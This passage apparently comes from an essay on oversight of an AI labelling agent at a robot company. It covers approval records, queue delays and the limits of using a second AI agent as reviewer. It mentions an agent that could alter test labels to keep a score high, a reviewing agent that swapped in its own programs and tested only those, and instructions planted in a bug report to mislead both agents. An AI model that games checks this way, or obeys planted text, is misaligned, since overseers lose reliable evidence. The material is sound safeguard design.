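Same decision as the agent proposed: yes
Approved version: digest c07a…
Reason: the test did not include wet surfaces
Approver: duty safety engineer (named account), did not run the test
Rules: safety-case policy, version 12
Decided: 3 March, 10:42
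Valid: once, until 4 March, 10:42
```

The second digest matters because the approver changed the text and the executor must promote the edited version. The time limit and single-use rule come from *Subjects, Not Authors* and prevent anyone from reusing the approval for a later write.

The "same decision" line shows whether the approver changed the agent's decision or only its wording. Here she accepted the test for the same claim and made the wording more accurate, so the answer is "yes". If she had filed the test under another claim, the answer would be "no". Shahid and colleagues suggest that many wording corrections indicate an agent that decides well but expresses its decisions badly, while many changed decisions indicate poor judgement.

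The record also has to distinguish a refusal to decide from a lack of response:

| Outcome | What happened | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | A person accepted this version | Lets the executor promote it |
| Rejected | A person decided against it | Ends the proposal |
| Abstained | A person looked and declined to decide | Sends it to another approver |
| No response | Nobody decided before the deadline | Leaves the live record alone and alerts the queue's owner |

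A safety engineer may abstain because she doesn't know the braking system, or miss the deadline because she was on holiday. If both appear as "pending", nobody knows whether to find a better-qualified person or send her a reminder. Neither an abstention nor a missed deadline should ever count as approval.

The log is append-only, so when the company reverses a promotion, it adds an entry and keeps the original approval. An investigator can still see who approved what. Like npm's version history, the log can't show whether the approver read the proposal.

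### Where a wrong label stops

Photograph 31406 shows a person in a wheelchair, partly hidden by a parked bicycle. The agent proposes changing the correct label, "person", to "static object". The error could be serious because the robots stop for people but steer around objects.

| Stage | What could stop the error | How it could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks | Nothing, since the label is on the permitted list | It passes |
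| Approval of the label | The approver looks at the photograph | The label is one of 500 in a campaign and not in the sample |
| Registry | Independently labelled test photographs reveal missed wheelchair users | One wrong label is too few to affect the score |
| Manifest | A trial on a few robots reveals the fault | The digest and plan are correct, and no wheelchair user passes |
| Safety case | Physical trials include wheelchair users | The only evidence is the test score |
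| Incident | An engineer traces a near miss to the label | The team accepts another cause and closes the incident |

The approver is probably the only person in this sequence who will see the photograph before training, and the low catch rate in the Claude Code study is a reason not to rely on that single check. If this is the only bad label that gets through, probably no one will ever notice it, but it will also do little harm among 100,000 others.

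An error is dangerous when the agent repeats it. Suppose the agent mislabels 300 of the 1,000 photographs of wheelchair users. The detector might then miss many of them on the street, and the independent test labels should reveal this before release. If the agent could also change the test labels, the score could stay high. The physical trials would then be the main protection, because a robot that fails to stop for a wheelchair user fails the trial regardless of the labels.

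If the detector reaches the robots anyway, the company can use the dataset lock to identify the versions trained on the photographs. It can then return the robots to an earlier version while it corrects the labels and trains a new one.

### Queues and delay

Every proposal that needs a person's review joins a queue. If 24 arrive each working day and the approvers can review 20, the backlog grows by four a day. After 30 working days, 120 proposals are waiting, and a new one takes six working days to reach the front. Some will be out of date by then because the live record has changed. The executor rejects those, and the agent proposes them again, which makes the queue longer.

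*Subjects, Not Authors* simulated a central approval team for many organisations that share data, in which each approver could review 20 drafts per period. If each organisation submitted one draft every five periods, the team needed one approver for every 100 to 138 organisations. If each submitted one draft every period, the team needed one approver for every 20 to 28. Limiting each organisation's submissions kept a single heavy user from blocking the others but didn't increase the team's capacity. The robot company could cap the agent's label proposals so they don't delay a safety claim.

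While a correct proposal waits for approval, the robots keep the old fault. Urgent repairs need the faster route for emergencies, but the company has to shorten the routine queue some other way. It can let the agent write low-risk records directly, approve campaigns, check a sample of routine closures or hire more approvers. It may also be tempted to let a second agent approve proposals.

### Approval by a second agent

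A second agent never tires, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) sets out the limits. Two reviewers can't both miss more errors than the better one misses alone. The share that both miss falls to the product of their miss rates only if their errors are independent (or lower, if one tends to catch what the other misses). With miss rates m₁ and m₂ and a correlation ρ between their errors, the share is:

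m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Suppose each agent misses 20% of wrong labels. If their errors were independent, 4% of wrong labels would get past both. The paper measured a correlation of 0.25 between two models' errors when they judged the same claims, which would raise that share to 8%. If the agents always missed the same labels, the share would be 20%, and the second agent would catch no additional errors.

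None of the ten recent models tested in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reviewed code well enough to serve as the check. Each model reviewed 2,180 code changes, half of them wrong. The lenient reviewers, including four Claude models, accepted 77–95% of the wrong changes. The strict ones, including GPT-6 Astra, rejected 41–58% of the correct changes.

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. A reviewing agent that could run code accepted none of 157 faulty short programs, though it also rejected 26 of 143 correct ones. But in 168 of the 171 reviews where it used commands, it replaced the program with its own version and ran only that, so its perfect record on faulty programs reflects strictness more than testing.

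Using a different model as the reviewer helps somewhat. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), 52.2% of findings overlapped when the same model reviewed the work twice, compared with 37–46% when different models reviewed it. The reviewer's evidence may matter more. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) cites a test in which models approved 62.9% of risky proposals when they voted on the same evidence, but 22.9% when they used independent sources.

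*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) explains that a second agent that reads the first agent's reasoning or tests can adopt its misunderstanding. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that without an outside specification, the reviewer can only compare the work with itself. An instruction planted in a bug report could also mislead both agents if both read it.

For photograph 31406, the second agent should therefore receive the image and the labelling guide, but not the proposed label or the reason for it. If it answers "person", the agents disagree and the photograph goes to an annotator. If it agrees with the proposed label, "static object", both agents may have the same difficulty with partly hidden wheelchairs, so their agreement shouldn't count as approval for any write that fails the rule for direct writing.
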